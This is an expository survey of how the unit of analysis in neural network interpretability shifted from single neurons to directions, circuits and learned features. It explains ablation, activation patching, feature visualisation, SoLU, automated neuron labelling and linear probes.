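# From neurons to parameter components: the changing unit of analysis in neural network interpretability, compared with the history of the gene

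## What a unit of analysis is and how one is tested

A neural network is a computer program that consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters. Engineers choose the network's layout and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts the weights until the network does well at a task such as recognising objects in photographs or predicting the next word of a text. Reading the weights one by one explains very little about how the network works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained network gets from its input to its output by studying what happens in between.

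To explain how a neural network works, a researcher has to decide what its parts are. A large language model computes millions of intermediate numbers, called activations, even for a short text. An explanation has to group these into parts and state what each part does. The kind of part the researcher chooses is the unit of analysis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the work into three steps that also apply to engines and software: taking the system apart, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. A network is harder to take apart than an engine because it has no visible boundaries between its parts. Since about 2012, researchers have tried individual neurons, directions in activation space, attention heads, and several kinds of part that they train a second network to find. The gene has a comparable history. It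 began as an unseen factor behind inherited traits and became several distinct molecular concepts.

### Neurons, layers and transformers

A neuron takes a list of numbers $x$, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant $b$, and puts the sum through a simple function $\sigma$, the nonlinearity:

$$a = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

A common choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinearity, a stack of layers could do no more than a single matrix multiplication. The output $a$ is the neuron's activation. A layer is a row of neurons that take the same input, and their activations form a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. These activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

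Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each token. Researchers call these vectors, as they change from layer to layer, the residual stream. Each layer adds to the stream twice, first from an attention block and then from a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ like this, leaving out a rescaling step called normalisation:

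$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The vector at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the blocks have added up to that point, so it makes sense to ask what one block contributed.

Attention blocks move information between tokens. Each block contains several attention heads that work in parallel. For every token, a head computes three short vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions available to it, turns the comparisons into proportions that sum to one, mixes the values in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream. In a sentence that begins "The parents", for example, a head can carry the information that the subject is plural to the position where the model has to predict the verb.

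The MLP works on each position separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ turns the vector into a longer list, $\sigma$ acts on each entry, and $W_2$ maps the result back to the width of the stream. Researchers usually call the entries of the longer list, just after $\sigma$ has been applied, the language model's neurons. Some writers use the word more loosely, for any coordinate of any activation vector.

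### The same activations along different axes

Suppose a layer has two coordinates, and that before the nonlinearity a word about animals gives the point $(1, 1)$ and a word about cooking gives $(1, -1)$. The first coordinate is 1 for both words, so on its own it responds to two unrelated topics. If we turn the axes clockwise by 45 degrees, the animal word is at $(0, 1.41)$ and the cooking word is at $(1.41, 0)$, so each topic has its own axis. Both descriptions are accurate, because turning the axes doesn't move the points.

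If the network's next step is a matrix multiplication, a researcher could rotate the activations, rotate the matrix to compensate, and get exactly the same output, so neither set of axes is special. ReLU is different because its result depends on the axes along which it is applied. Along the original axes, it changes the cooking word's $(1, -1)$ to $(1, 0)$. Along the rotated axes, the same word is $(1.41, 0)$, which ReLU would leave unchanged because it has no negative entry. A nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately therefore singles out one set of axes, which researchers call a privileged basis.

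The activations inside an MLP have a privileged basis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the MLP's output does not, because $W_2$ has mixed the coordinates. The residual stream should not have one either, since the blocks that use it begin with matrix multiplications, but in practice its coordinates are special. An Anthropic paper, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, rules out normalisation and rounding error as causes and provisionally attributes the effect to training, specifically to Adam, a widely used algorithm that rescales its updates for each dimension separately.

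A privileged basis is a reason to look at neurons first, but it doesn't guarantee that they will be interpretable. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the convenient case, an image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual property, such as red. But many real neurons are polysemantic, responding to several seemingly unrelated things. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

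### What researchers ask a unit to do

People may mean different things when they call a unit good. They may mean that it has a meaning, in that its activation rises and falls with something a person can name. They may mean that it performs a step of the computation, so that one can state how the network uses it to reach an answer. Or they may mean that an engineer can turn it up or down to change the network's behaviour in a predictable way.

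A unit need not do all three jobs. For example, activations can carry information that the network does not appear to use. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict some property from a network's activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which probes recovered linguistic properties that the network did not need for its task, and other work in which a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to whether the network used the information.

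A step in a computation may also not match any single part of the architecture. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) reports on small transformers trained on sequences with several independent hidden factors. The networks represented the factors in separate, perpendicular parts of the residual stream, but the attention heads did not have to be divided up the same way, because only their summed contribution had to be right for each factor. In such a network, a group of heads carries out the step together, and a researcher who studies one head at a time may never find it.

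One direction in the residual stream can serve as a handle on refusal, since adding or removing it can make a language model more or less likely to refuse a request. Barez and colleagues warn that this does not show the direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one. "Feature" has several meanings in this field, but under their definition a feature must do two of the jobs, predicting the presence of a concept and influencing behaviour that involves it. Their standard is sensible, though a unit can meet it while its place in the computation remains unknown.

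### Tests of meaning and of reconstruction

The usual way to find out what a unit means is to run the network on a large body of text, collect the passages that activate the unit most, and look for what they share. A person or a language model then writes a label, such as "words of praise". This takes little effort but can mislead, because the top passages are weak evidence of what the unit does at moderate activations. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) notes that such labels often have both low precision and low recall, meaning that the unit is inactive on text that fits the label and active on text that does not. A stricter check is to use the label to make predictions on new text. Barez and colleagues propose measuring how much better people predict a model's behaviour with an explanation than without one.

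Some units are not part of the original network. A researcher trains an extra module to find them, and it then matters how much of the original the new units preserve. Reconstruction error measures this. One version compares the rebuilt activations $\hat h$ with the real ones and reports the share of the variance that is missing:

$$\text{unexplained variance} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

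where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Another version puts $\hat h$ back into the network and looks at the loss, the number that measures how badly the network predicts. Say the loss is 3.0 normally, 7.0 when the researcher wipes out the activations, and 3.4 with the rebuilt ones. The reconstruction has then recovered $(7.0 - 3.4)/(7.0 - 3.0)$, or 90 percent, of the lost performance.

Reconstruction alone is too weak a test, since a module that copied its input would score perfectly. Researchers therefore also ask for sparsity, which for these modules means that only a few units are active on any one input. Making the units sparser tends to make reconstruction worse. Even a good score on both does not show that the network itself uses these units. Nobody knows beforehand what the true units are, so Mueller and colleagues treat reconstruction as a proxy for what researchers would like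 to measure.

### Tests by intervention

Researchers test whether a unit matters to behaviour by changing it and observing the output. Ablation removes the unit's contribution. Zero ablation sets its activation to 0, which is simple but can put the network into a state it never normally enters. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a set of inputs, which removes information specific to the current input.

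Activation patching replaces a unit's activation with its activation from another run. For example, the prompt "The parents" should be followed by "are", and "The parent" by "is". The researcher runs the model on "The parent", saves one unit's activation, then runs the model on "The parents" and overwrites that unit's activation with the saved value. If this shifts the model's prediction towards "is", the unit carries information about grammatical number that the model uses. The effect is scored so that 0 means the patch changed nothing and 1 means it produced the whole difference between the two prompts, though scores can fall outside that range.

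Both tests can give misleading results. After researchers ablate an attention head, later parts of the network partly compensate for the loss, by an amount that varies between inputs, so a small effect does not prove that the head contributed nothing. A large effect can be just as hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches, in which briefly silencing one brain region disrupts the bird's song at once because it upsets circuits downstream, while permanently destroying the region causes only a temporary deficit. Patching results also depend on how the researcher builds the second prompt and which output they measure. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026) finds that a component's measured effect varies widely between inputs, and that methods for combining many such measurements into a broader account amplify the variation.

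That larger picture is usually a circuit, a set of units and the connections between them that together produce a behaviour. Two scores are common for circuits. Arora and colleagues define them with a metric $m$, which in the example above is the score that the model gives to "are" minus the score that it gives to "is". Write $M$ for the whole model, $C$ for the model with every unit outside the circuit mean-ablated, $\overline{C}$ for the model with the circuit itself mean-ablated, and $\varnothing$ for the model with everything ablated. Then, averaging over inputs $x$,

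$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C,x) - m(\varnothing,x)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M,x) - m(\varnothing,x)]}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(\overline{C},x) - m(\varnothing,x)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M,x) - m(\varnothing,x)]}$$

A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. If the average of $m$ is 4.0 for the whole model, 0 with everything ablated, 3.6 for the circuit alone and 1.0 for the rest alone, then faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.25. The circuit is nearly sufficient, but the rest of the network still gets a quarter of the whole model's score without it, so the circuit probably leaves out parts of the network that contribute to the task.

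Both words have more than one meaning. Barez and colleagues use "completeness" for how much of a behaviour the chosen parts account for, so higher is better. In a 2024 preprint of their survey, Mueller and colleagues observed that "faithfulness" has two senses. Some researchers want a circuit to match everything the model does, including the parts that work against the right answer, while others want only the parts that help. With the formula above, leaving out the harmful parts can raise the score above 1.

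### Units as causal mediators

Ablation and patching are the same operation with different replacement values, and Mueller and colleagues build a general account of units on it. In the study of causes, a mediator is something that lies between a cause and its effect and passes the influence on. The input to a network is a cause, the output is an effect, and anything computed in between can be a mediator: a neuron, a head, a whole layer, or a combination of these. The indirect effect measures how much a mediator $V$ matters,

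$$\mathrm{IE} = m(V = v \mid X = x) - m(\mathrm{do}(V = v') \mid X = x)$$

where $v$ is the value that $V$ takes naturally on input $x$, and "do" means that the experimenter sets it to $v'$ by force. A gain of this account is that it puts all the units on one footing. Earlier surveys had sorted the field by method, which hid the fact that different methods often shared a unit and therefore its weaknesses.

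A large indirect effect is not enough to make a good unit. Mueller and colleagues add sparsity, here in the sense of using as little of the network as possible; generality, or covering the widest range of inputs; selectivity, or accounting for the behaviour in question and little else; and faithfulness to the original model. The criteria have to work together, because the entire network, taken as one unit, would be perfectly faithful and explain nothing. When the aim is to explain behaviour to people, the unit must also be understandable, which is the hardest criterion to measure. How the criteria trade off depends on the kind of unit:

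| Unit | Strengths | Weaknesses | Suitable for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole layers | Few of them; broad coverage | Hold too much at once to interpret | Locating or editing a behaviour |
| Neurons and attention heads | Part of the model; one can list and test them all | Often polysemantic | Locating a behaviour; checking a hypothesis |
| Single directions that match no neuron | Selective; easier to interpret | Infinitely many; the search may distort the model | Explaining behaviour without a prior hypothesis |
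| Subspaces of several dimensions | Can hold a concept spread over many neurons | Need a hypothesis and carefully paired inputs | Checking a hypothesis |

Neurons and heads have the advantage of already being parts of the network, so no training step can introduce something that was not there. But the part one is looking for may not be a single neuron, and searching groups of neurons soon becomes impossible, because $n$ neurons form $2^n - 1$ groups.

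Mueller and colleagues conclude that the best unit depends on the researcher's goal. Hu and colleagues emphasize that researchers should treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis about the phenomenon, which evidence from finer or coarser units can overturn. In their example from the prefrontal cortex, experimenters could still read task information from the population of neurons after excluding every neuron that was individually selective for it. Anyone who had settled on the selective neurons as the unit would have missed this. The two views are partly compatible, since researchers can choose a phenomenon to suit their goal and then use evidence to find the unit that explains it. But if the right unit is just the most useful one, researchers with different goals can keep using different units indefinitely, and there may be no experiment that could decide between them.

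### The units in order of appearance

The dates below are roughly when each unit drew the most attention. The periods overlap a good deal, and no unit fell out of use when the next one was introduced.

- Single neurons, up to 2023. The practice goes back to 1986, when Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams inspected the individual units and weights of their small networks; work on large image networks followed from about 2012.
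- Linear directions, from 2013: vectors in activation space that may combine many neurons.
- Circuits, from 2020: sets of connected units, which researchers have since built out of neurons, heads and learned units alike.
- Attention heads, mainly 2021 to 2023.
- Sparse autoencoder latents, 2023 to 2026: entries in a long list of numbers, few of them nonzero at once, from which a small extra network rebuilds the activations.
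- Transcoder and crosscoder features, 2024 to 2026. A transcoder reproduces what a layer does, from its input to its output; a crosscoder rebuilds the activations of several layers or several models at once.
- Parameter components, 2025 to 2026: pieces that add up to the network's weights, each meant to do one job.
- Neurons again, 2025 to 2026, this time with better methods for finding the ones that matter.

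## Single neurons as the unit, up to 2023

### From cells in the cortex to units in a program

Neuroscientists had studied brains one cell at a time for decades before anyone trained a large artificial network. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. Many cells hardly reacted to diffuse light but fired strongly when the experimenters showed the cat a bar or an edge at a particular angle, and stopped firing when they turned the bar away from that angle. By recording from one cell, they could identify a visual property that it detected.

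In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow generalized findings like these into what he called a neuron doctrine for perceptual psychology. He proposed that what an animal perceives corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons. In his account, each of these neurons stands for a pattern of events about as complex as those a single word describes, and a higher firing rate means greater certainty that the pattern is present. He thought perceiving a whole scene would take several of these neurons, much as a sentence takes several words.

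This way of working is far easier with an artificial network. A researcher can record every neuron on every input and set any neuron to any value. The architecture specifies all the neurons, and its privileged basis is another reason to start with them. The method has had clear successes. In one study cited by Mueller and colleagues, David Bau and colleagues found neurons in an image generator that were responsible for trees and windows, then confirmed their role by switching them off or forcing them on.

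### Concepts as patterns over many units

Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart, who helped develop neural networks, argued in 1986 for distributed representations, in which each concept is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many concepts. The alternative is a localist representation, which has one unit per concept.

Distributed representations can encode more concepts with the same number of units. Ten units can represent ten concepts if each concept has its own unit, 45 if each concept is a pair of active units, and 252 if each is a set of five. Similar concepts can also have overlapping patterns, so that what a network learns about chimpanzees carries over to gorillas. But patterns get mixed up when several are active at once. If each concept is a pair and units 1, 2, 3 and 4 are all on, the concepts present could be 1–2 and 3–4, or 1–3 and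 2–4. Distributed representations therefore work best when few concepts occur together.

Paul Smolensky, another member of that group, described the activations of units and the strengths of patterns as two sets of axes for the same space. He concluded in 1988 that concepts correspond to the patterns, although the exact rules of processing hold only for the units, because the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. If he was right, the unit of meaning differs from the unit of computation, and researchers will not find both in the single neuron.

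Barlow's view and the distributed view both allow several neurons to be active for one scene. They differ over whether a single neuron has a meaning of its own, which researchers can check by looking at neurons in trained networks.

### Feature visualisation

The simplest check is to collect the images that activate a neuron most. However, if every one of them shows a dog's head above a collar, the researcher can't tell which of the two matters. Feature visualisation gets around this by constructing an image for the neuron. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues used an early version in 2009. The procedure keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the pixels:

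1. Choose a neuron and start with an image $x_0$ of random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and record the neuron's activation, $a(x_0)$.
3. Compute the gradient of the activation, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the activation would rise if that pixel became brighter.
4. Change all the pixels by a small step in the direction that raises the activation.
5. Repeat with the new image, often hundreds of times.

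With step size $\eta$, each round is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x a(x_t)$$

Optimising an image only to activate a neuron tends to produce fine-grained speckle that activates the neuron strongly but has no recognisable content. Researchers therefore penalise abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift and rotate the image slightly between steps so that only robust patterns survive. These constraints make the image readable but also influence what it looks like. Each image shows only one way to activate the neuron, so researchers often produce several at once and optimise them to differ from one another.

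Fortune (2021), reporting on OpenAI's study of CLIP, a network that learned from 400 million captioned images, described the resulting picture as a neuron's "Platonic ideal" of a concept. Some of CLIP's neurons corresponded to particular famous people, emotions or regions of the world. But these pictures don't prove what a neuron does. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) cites experiments in which researchers easily made feature visualisations misleading and manipulated labels that relied only on the highest activations. Because the tampering was deliberate, the experiments don't show that the pictures mislead in ordinary networks, but they are a good reason to want other evidence as well.

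### "Zoom In" and the circuits of an image classifier

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) combined several kinds of evidence in *Zoom In*, an essay from OpenAI. They had spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. InceptionV1 is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so a "curve detector" can detect a curve anywhere in the picture.

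The essay makes three openly speculative claims, modelled on the founding claims of cell theory. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously. The third, known as universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Although the first claim defines the unit as a direction, the group mostly studied single neurons and turned to other directions when a neuron made no sense.

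The best-studied examples are the curve detectors in an early layer. Each responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation, and together the family covers the full circle. Olah and colleagues list seven tests:

- Feature visualisation produces curves.
- The photographs that activate a detector most contain curves in the expected orientation, and those that activate it moderately contain less perfect ones.
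- Artificial drawings of curves activate it near the right orientation, while straight lines and sharp corners have little effect.
- If the researcher rotates a photograph that activates one detector, its activation fades and the next detector in the family takes over.
- The weights coming into the detector spell out a method for finding curves.
- The later neurons that use its output detect things that involve curves, such as circles and spirals.
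- A researcher who sets all the weights by hand, following this account, gets detectors that behave much like the originals.

The last three tests examine the neuron's role in the computation, which pictures and photographs can't show. A curve detector gets its main inputs from simpler curve detectors one layer earlier. A five-by-five grid of weights connects an early detector to a later one, and when the two have the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve. At each point along this curve, an early detector that finds a matching piece of curve raises the later neuron's activation, while one with the opposite orientation lowers it. Many smaller weights remain unexplained, and the tests don't rule out a rare or weak second cause of firing. Still, this is about as much evidence as anyone has gathered for the meaning of a neuron.

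A larger circuit, which recognises dogs' heads, runs through four layers. It has separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other and feed into neurons that respond to heads facing either way. In a later layer, a car detector has positive weights from window detectors in the upper part of its receptive field and from wheel detectors in the lower part, so one can read from the weights that it responds to windows above wheels.

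The essay had less evidence for universality. The group had seen curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network as well as InceptionV1, but called this evidence anecdotal. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) later tested universality systematically in language models in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They ran 100 million tokens through five GPT-2 models trained from different random weights and correlated every pair of neurons across models. Only 1 to 5 percent of neurons had consistent counterparts. This is evidence against the neuron as a unit common to all networks, but the models could still share features that lie along other directions in activation space.

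### The cat and car neuron

InceptionV1 also contains a neuron, 4e:55, that responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert discussed it in a 2017 article on feature visualisation. The visualisations show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, which suggests that the neuron does not detect some subtle property that cats and cars share. The neuron became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, although researchers proposed a different reading in 2026.

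Such neurons make circuits much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which a researcher can't examine one at a time. InceptionV1 has a clean car neuron, built from windows and wheels, in one layer, but in the next it spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues took this as a sign that the mixing serves a purpose, and suggested superposition as the explanation. At least for cars, the later layer fits Hinton's description, in which many neurons share a concept and each also represents other concepts.

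### An architecture meant to give cleaner neurons

Neurons in language models proved harder to understand than those in image classifiers. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, a paper from Anthropic, tried to change the network so that its neurons would be easier to read. They replaced the usual nonlinearity in the MLP with

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

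where softmax turns a list of numbers into positive proportions that sum to one and gives the largest numbers most of the total. Large activations therefore suppress small ones, and $(4, 1, 4, 1)$ becomes roughly $(2, 0, 2, 0)$. The function also penalises features that spread over many neurons. A signal of $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ comes out at about $(3.8, 0, 0, 0)$, nearly as strong as before, while $(2, 2, 2, 2)$, which has the same length, shrinks to $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, a quarter of its former length.

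On its own, the change made models perform only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller. An extra normalisation step, which rescales the activations to a standard size after the SoLU, removed this loss.

Investigating a handful of neurons thoroughly had taken two papers in the case of the curve detectors, so Elhage and colleagues used a quicker test. Some of them spent one or two minutes on each neuron, looking at about 20 text snippets without knowing which model the neuron came from. They marked it interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. They judged 60 neurons from each of ten models, one ordinary and one SoLU at each of five sizes. In models of 1 to 40 layers, about 35 percent of the neurons were interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60 percent in the SoLU models. At 64 layers the gain was much smaller,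 from 33 to 42 percent. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so SoLU was responsible for only part of the improvement.

The new models did let the team find things it could not find before. One neuron responded to numbers only when they counted people. Three others responded to the word "die", one each in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. In a one-layer model, the team could check both what activated one neuron and how it affected the output. The neuron fired on base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits, and made more base64 more likely.

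But SoLU may also have hidden other features, which stayed mixed together in the network where researchers were less likely to look. A feature spread over many neurons produces small activations, which are easy to overlook, and the extra normalisation can then scale them up for the rest of the network to use. To check for this, one author sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responded to "left" and "right". After the normalisation, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The check was informal and not blinded, but its result fits with the recovery in performance when the normalisation was added. The team later became more pessimistic about the measure itself, because it covers only a neuron's strongest activations.

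### Automated labels for GPT-2 XL

A large model has too many neurons for people to spend even two minutes on each. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL (48 layers of 6,400 neurons).

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the procedure. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and recorded the activations. For each neuron, GPT-4 received the five excerpts with the highest activations, with the value at every token, and wrote a short explanation such as "citations". GPT-4 then received only the explanation and new excerpts, and had to predict the neuron's activation at each token. The score is the correlation between these simulated activations $s$ and the real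 ones $a$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(s, a)}{\sigma_s\,\sigma_a}$$

where $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_a$ are their standard deviations. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly in proportion, and 0 means that the explanation is no help in predicting the activations.

Most explanations scored poorly. The average score was 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), and scores fell in deeper layers. For 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 percent, the explanation accounted for more than half of the variance in activation (a correlation above about 0.7). Over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI said most of these were not very interesting.

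A low score may result from a weak explainer. Humans wrote better explanations than GPT-4, but theirs also scored low. Lee and colleagues simplified the prompt, which raised the average score on randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125 when GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the change made no significant difference. Better prompts alone did not make most neurons explainable. Some neurons may have several meanings, and others may track a single concept that people have no word for.

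A high score doesn't guarantee that a label is correct either. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, point out that the score was based on only ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If "2001" occurs in one excerpt in a thousand, the five random excerpts will expose the mistake only about 0.5 percent of the time.

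Huang and colleagues therefore took 300 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, wrote test sentences to fit each label, and searched for other text that activated each neuron. On average, a neuron fired on 64 percent of the text that fitted its label, and only 50 percent of the text it fired on fitted the label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" did not respond to one instance of "Thursday" but did respond in a sentence about Philadelphia. Within this group, a higher score did not go with a more accurate label (correlation −0.1), though the scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, so a relationship would have been hard to detect.

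The score also doesn't measure what a neuron does to the rest of the network. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that fires on full stops might signal that a capital letter comes next or help count sentences. Bills and colleagues tried a score based on ablation, but it took a lot of compute, and Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* notes that they mostly used correlation as a proxy for it.

To test the labels causally, Huang and colleagues used activation patching. If certain neurons carry the year, then copying their activations from the prompt "The year after 2000 is" into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons picked using GPT-4's labels had no more effect than neurons picked at random, though labels about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had much larger effects, but only when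 hundreds were patched together, and the team found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer. They concluded that individual neurons are not the best unit for understanding causes. The single-neuron test is strict, since a neuron could have a clear meaning and still be one of hundreds that carry the same information. The failure of the labels is more damaging, because on most tasks groups of neurons that supposedly shared a meaning did no better than random groups of the same size.

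## Linear directions and the theory of superposition, 2013 to 2022

### Word vectors and random directions

Directions were already an alternative to neurons as the unit of analysis in 2013, ten years before Huang and colleagues tested the labels GPT-4 had written for neurons. For a direction $v$, the dot product $v \cdot h$ measures how strongly the activations $h$ point along it. A neuron is the special case in which $v$ has a single 1 and zeros everywhere else.

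The idea became famous through word vectors, lists of numbers that a small network learns for each word while it practises predicting nearby words. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) that if one takes the vector for "King", subtracts "Man" and adds "Woman", the closest word is "Queen". In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" lands nearest to "Paris". The step from a male word to its female counterpart is thus roughly the same vector in different places:

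$$e(\text{queen}) - e(\text{king}) \approx e(\text{woman}) - e(\text{man})$$

That shared step is a direction for gender. There is no reason to expect it to align with a coordinate axis, because word vectors have no privileged basis.

The arithmetic is less reliable than the famous examples suggest. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, got 75 percent of analogy questions right on one test but under 30 percent on a larger one.

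Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues raised the same doubt about coordinates in image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They compared the images that most activate a neuron with the images $x$ that have the largest $v \cdot \phi(x)$, where $v$ is a random direction and $\phi(x)$ is the layer's activations. In a network that reads handwritten digits, one random direction picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. In both this network and AlexNet, a classifier of photographs, the sets of images for random directions looked as coherent as the sets for neurons. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning is in the space as a whole rather than in the individual neurons.

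If they were right, studying neurons one by one made little sense. But the evidence was a visual impression of the few images that activated each direction most, which reveals little about what the direction does on the rest of the data.

### Rotating the axes

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the impression with a count. They assembled a set of images in which people had marked the regions that show particular objects, parts, textures, materials and colours. For each neuron, they kept the regions where its activation was in its top 0.5 percent and compared them with the regions marked for each concept:

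$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area in both}}{\text{area in either}}$$

A neuron counted as a detector for its best concept if this score exceeded 0.04, a lenient threshold. A layer's score was the number of different concepts its neurons detected.

They then randomly rotated the axes of a layer of 256 neurons in a version of AlexNet that recognises scenes. The number of concepts they found fell by 80 percent, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. If most directions were meaningful, a random rotation would have changed which concepts they found, but not how many. The rotation destroys no information, since the next layer could undo it. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found a significant drop in two more networks.

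This is better evidence than Szegedy and colleagues gave, although the count misses any concept that the labels leave out. It shows that neurons are easier to read than random directions, but not that they are the most readable directions.

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) later searched for good directions instead of drawing them at random. They grouped similar activations in an early layer of an image classifier and took one direction from each group. They scored each direction by how similar its five most activating images were to one another, using an automated measure that agreed fairly well with human judgements in early layers. The directions they found scored higher than the neurons, though the method may have a built-in advantage, since images with similar activations often look alike.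 This result is consistent with neurons being better than random directions, because these directions were found by a search.

### Probes and concept vectors

A researcher who already has a concept in mind can find a direction for it by training a linear probe, which computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

from a layer's activations $h$. Here $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ predicts whether the concept is present. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) used probes to follow an image classifier's progress, and found that they separated the classes better at each successive layer. Only the last layer had to make the classes linearly separable, and the earlier ones came to prepare for it.

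Concept activation vectors, which *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced, add a test of influence. Suppose we want to know whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras. We collect pictures with and without stripes, train a linear classifier to tell their activations apart, and take the vector $v_C$ that points towards the striped side. For each picture $x$ of a zebra, we then compute

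$$S(x) = \nabla_h\, g(h(x)) \cdot v_C$$

where $g$ is the network's score for "zebra" as a function of the activations. $S(x)$ says how fast the score would rise if the activations moved a little towards "striped". *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a paper on how to attack such methods, describes the last step: average $S$ over the class and use a statistical test to compare the result with what random pictures give. Researchers can choose concepts after the network has been trained, but the method can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to collect pictures of.

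A probe's weights and a vector added to activations are both lists of numbers of the same length, but Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* why they aren't interchangeable. Suppose we rewrite a network so that its first activation coordinate is ten times larger and later weights compensate. A step of $(1, 1)$ in activation space becomes $(10, 1)$, but a probe with weights $(1, 1)$ needs weights $(0.1, 1)$ to give the same reading. The two vectors now point in different directions, although the network still computes the same function. In their work on refusal, Andy Arditi and colleagues added a vector of a certain length to the activations and also removed that vector's direction from them. Both interventions worked, but Yao and colleagues argue that they support two different claims about refusal.

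### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers now usually describe these findings as support for the linear representation hypothesis. In the form that Elhage and colleagues gave it in *Toy Models of Superposition*, each feature $i$ has a direction $W_i$, and the activations are a weighted sum:

$$h = \sum_i x_i W_i$$

where $x_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present. The features can be complicated, nonlinear functions of the input, such as whether a picture contains a dog's snout. Only the last step, from the features to the activations, has to be linear.

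Elhage and colleagues argue that linear representations suit the way networks compute. Most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in one step if its weights match the feature's direction. A feature in a more complicated format would take several layers to extract.

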